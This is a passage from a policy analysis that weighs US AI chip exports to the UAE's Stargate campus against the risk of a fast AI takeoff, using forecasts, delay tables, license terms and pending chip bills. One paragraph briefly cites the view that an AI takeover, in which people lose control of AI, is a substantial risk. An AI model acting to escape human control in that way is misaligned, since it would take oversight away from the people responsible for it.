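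*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the surveys reached 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, median US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Growth of 17% would fit a fast takeoff, but the model calculated that figure from the answers, and nobody predicted it directly. The staff figure may also be higher partly because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

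Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has written that he sees a substantial risk of an AI takeover, in which people lose control of AI. L measures a different harm, the loss to American developers from having fewer chips. Someone who expects a takeover soon should probably raise p, but might also lower L if they think a few days' delay does no harm.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone closer to the start of a takeoff. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its three forecasters gives a 60% chance of this by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming nobody slows development down.

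The project's simplest model shows where such dates come from. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes the companies' engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to the first half of 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

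An automated coder might not lead to a fast takeoff, either. The project now accounts for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

Estimating p from any of this takes judgment. If half the cases with an automated coder by 2030 led to a fast takeoff soon afterward, p would be about 30%. An analyst who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would probably set p below 5%. The break-even probability of 25% lies between the two, so the decision seems at first to depend on which forecast is right.

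### The year of the takeoff

Exported chips don't stay important for long, but the simple rule assigns the same opportunity cost to every fast takeoff. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write that AI chips need replacing after only three to five years. The exported chips' share of total compute shrinks even sooner. If American-owned compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the 2.02 million H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE will fall from 2.2% of it in January 2028 to 0.9% in January 2029 and 0.35% in January 2030.

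A data center can't contribute until it is built. The table assumes that Stargate UAE opens on Epoch AI's schedule. It uses the delay formula for a one-year takeoff in which research speed is proportional to compute.

| Takeoff begins | Stargate UAE's share of American-owned compute | Delay, middle case | Delay, high case with no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 0.4% (first 200 MW only) | 10 hours | 1.4 days |
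| January 2028 | 2.2% | 2.2 days | 7.4 days |
| January 2029 | 0.9% | 21 hours | 2.9 days |
| Mid-2030s | None of the original chips still in use | None from those chips | None from those chips |

If a takeoff began in mid-2027, the later Stargate buildings would still be under construction, so they couldn't yet provide any computing power. The US government might want to send the chips meant for those buildings to American developers instead. But approved buyers in the UAE no longer need a license, so the government would have to change that rule first, which could take too long in a fast takeoff.

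In January 2029 the whole gigawatt would be running, but American companies would have 2.5 times the compute they had a year earlier. By then, the danger would come from further exports. If the UAE took its full quota from 2026 through 2028, all in GB300s, it would have received 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7% of American-owned compute. If the first gigawatt opened a year late with newer chips than planned, its share would also be above 0.9%.

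For decisions about today's exports, a fast takeoff in 2035 belongs mostly with the slow futures. By then, operators would have replaced every chip that reached Abu Dhabi before 2028. The site might be full of the latest chips, but Washington will have years to decide whether to allow those. The United States would also have had most of a decade's benefits from the alliance before the takeoff began.

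Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and a 70% chance of a slow or later one. If L were three times B in all three years, the combined p of 30% would exceed the break-even of 25%, and the simple rule would be to refuse the deal. But L is that large only for a takeoff in 2028. Scaled by the delays in the table, it is about 0.6 × B for 2027 and 1.2 × B for 2029. The expected loss is then 0.1 × (0.6 + 3 + 1.2) × B, or about 0.5 × B, against an expected gain of 0.7 × B. The deal is therefore worth making, even for someone with timelines nearly as short as the AI Futures Project's.

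The result would flip again if L were five times B at its peak. So for Stargate UAE, it is harder to avoid the argument about how much a few days are worth than the argument about dates.

Approving every deal on this basis without adding up the delays would be a mistake. The high estimate for the UAE and Saudi Arabia together was 4.4% of American-owned compute in January 2028, which gives a delay of more than four days with middle values for displacement and access. If Washington then offered the same terms to several more countries, the total delay might become serious even though each agreement passed the test.

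### License terms and the quantities they change

Washington can also change the deal instead of accepting or refusing it. The table applies several possible terms, one at a time, to the full gigawatt in January 2028.

| Term | What it changes | Net compute loss, middle case |
|---|---|---|
| No extra terms | | 0.6% |
| Only 200 MW until a review | Exported compute | 0.07% |
| American ownership of the chips | Usable share, from 0.55 to about 0.73 | 0.4% |
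| American buyers get first refusal | Displacement rate, toward zero; fewer chips exported | Near zero |
| Ceiling at a quarter of the largest American site | Exported compute | 0.3% |
| Right to reclaim capacity from local customers | Usable share, from 0.55 to about 0.69 | 0.4% |

Staged licenses are useful mainly because forecasts keep changing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and then, in 2026, moved them earlier. An official who can wait until late 2027 to approve the other 800 MW will know more about the speed of AI research than anyone does now.

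The wait is worthwhile if the benefit it is expected to give up is smaller than the loss it is expected to avoid. Suppose p is 20%, L is three times B, and a review would recognize half of all fast takeoffs in time to stop the second stage. Staging then avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 × B, or 0.3 × B. The wait gives up some of B in the 80% of cases where takeoff is slow, so staging is worthwhile if that share of B is less than 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. If p is only 5%, the limit is about 8%. A one-year wait for benefits that build up over twenty years might give up 5% of B, which is below both limits.

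The wait could cause no delay if Washington carried out its review during construction, since the chips can't be used until the building is finished. But investors would have to spend money on buildings without knowing whether they will be allowed to fill them with chips, and some would want a discount or a guarantee.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of cutting off future licenses the US government's strongest tool for making partners keep their promises. The July 2026 rule removed much of that threat. G42's approval expires in April 2027, but OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no such deadline. If Oracle bought the chips for Stargate UAE, G42's deadline might not delay the project.

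American ownership raises the usable share but doesn't protect data centers from Iranian missiles. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that any Gulf company receiving very large shipments should be a joint venture with American firms or a subsidiary of one. They also prefer several competing recipients to one. A government could still seize and combine several companies' data centers, but that would be harder than taking over a single company's cluster.

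Giving domestic buyers priority affects the displacement rate. The best-known proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made Nvidia and its competitors offer chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The act wouldn't have put American buyers ahead of those in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are not under such an embargo.

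A version that covered the Gulf would avoid the loss, but the United States would give up most of the deal. American companies would have first refusal, so they would lose nothing when a chip they had turned down was exported. While supply is short, though, they would take most of the chips, and Stargate UAE might have to wait years for enough to fill it.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a July report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a ceiling on partners' compute. Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and give other partners "subfrontier" compute, enough to run and adapt models but not to lead in developing them. Egan would trust Britain and Australia with frontier work, which could also relieve shortages at American sites. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would still get secure data centers, with safeguards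 to stop them from overtaking the United States. To make the limit easier to accept, Egan would help partners get useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier clusters.

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They wrote that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers, and that over a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. The last figure is already out of date, since Colossus 2 has 1.48 million. A fixed ceiling would soon be either meaningless or needlessly strict, depending on how technology and budgets changed.

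A ceiling set as a fraction of the largest American site would rise as American sites grow. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so a limit of one quarter would be 925,000, less than half of what Epoch AI expects at Stargate UAE. Such a ceiling would mostly delay a partner from reaching a given capability, not prevent it. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a cluster a quarter the size of today's largest could match the capabilities produced by today's largest training runs after 16 months.

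A right to reclaim capacity is meant to free chips that local customers are using in a crisis. A contract could let OpenAI move those customers to smaller models or suspend their service if the US government declared an emergency. If that raised the share usable with the host's cooperation from 0.5–0.85 to 0.8–0.9, the overall usable share would rise from 0.55 to about 0.69. The right would have to be in the contract before the crisis, and the Emirati government would have to be willing to honor it even when its own ministries lost service.

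Other conditions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies, affect the value of the alliance but not the compute loss. A 2025 Lawfare article warned that without firm commitments of this kind, the United States could give away its technological leverage for little.

### What conditions cost in goodwill

The main objection to all these terms is that partners resent them. Gulf governments already worry that the turmoil at Nvidia will make Washington slower to approve exports, as Hancock reported in November. Egan, who favors a ceiling, also warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy acknowledge that foreign governments will try to exclude the power to end their chip supply from a deal.

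This cost can go into the same calculation. Requiring American ownership would reduce the compute loss at Stargate UAE by about 39%. If p is 20% and L is three times B, the expected saving is 0.2 × 3 × 0.39 × B, or about 0.23B. The requirement is then worth imposing unless it would destroy more than 29% of the slow-takeoff benefits. If p is 5%, that limit falls to about 6%. People with long timelines therefore have good reason to be impatient with conditions that people with short timelines find obviously sensible.

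For now, the UAE has few ways to act on its resentment, since Huawei can't supply a gigawatt campus before about 2030. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably higher than it would be for years. Conditions that end before Huawei becomes a serious alternative should do less harm than permanent ones.

Timing affects goodwill too. The UAE received license-free access in July as a reward for its help in the Iran war, and it would probably mind losing that access more than it would have minded never receiving it. A better time to add terms is April 2027, when G42's approval is up for renewal, because both sides already expect to negotiate then. A published list of tests for the next stage would also be easier to plan around than a license decision delayed for months without explanation.

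### The chip bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three chip bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The final text had not yet been released.

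The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. In March, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) described a version of the bill that defined those countries as China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and any other embargoed country that the secretary of state adds. The Gulf partners aren't among them. Congress's blocking power copies the procedure for arms sales, where members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without ever stopping a sale.

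That version would also help American owners in the Gulf. It exempted qualifying American cloud companies from some license requirements in countries outside the restricted list, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. This would give a company like Oracle a reason to buy the chips for a foreign site itself instead of leaving that to a local partner. Khawam says the exemption was a response to the fear that slow licensing pushes partners toward Chinese suppliers.

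The GAIN AI Act, which is not one of the three, passed the Senate in 2025, but congressional negotiators left it out of that year's defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Part of the idea survives in AI Overwatch. Under the Senate text of July 2026, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale of less advanced chips to a country of concern won't undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

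Keeping chips from China would slightly raise the displacement rate for Gulf exports, because the next buyer in line would more often be American. If the share that would otherwise have gone to American developers rose from 0.9 to 0.94, the middle estimate of the rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. American developers would still be better off overall, because they would get some of the chips that China would have bought.

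The Chip Security Act affects the Gulf more directly. It would have the Commerce Department require location checks or inventories for advanced chips sent abroad, including to friendly countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027, possibly a year after the first 100,000 GB300s started running in Abu Dhabi. It is unclear whether chips already installed would have to be retrofitted. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a site could prepare for, and argues that surprise visits would catch more. According to Faisal, Nvidia is moving sooner and will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software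 that can track its processors.

The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. If that slowed Huawei's production, the Gulf states would have to wait longer for a Chinese alternative. Washington could then attach stricter terms to its chip exports with less risk of losing the Gulf states as customers, but those exports would also matter less for keeping Huawei out of the Gulf.
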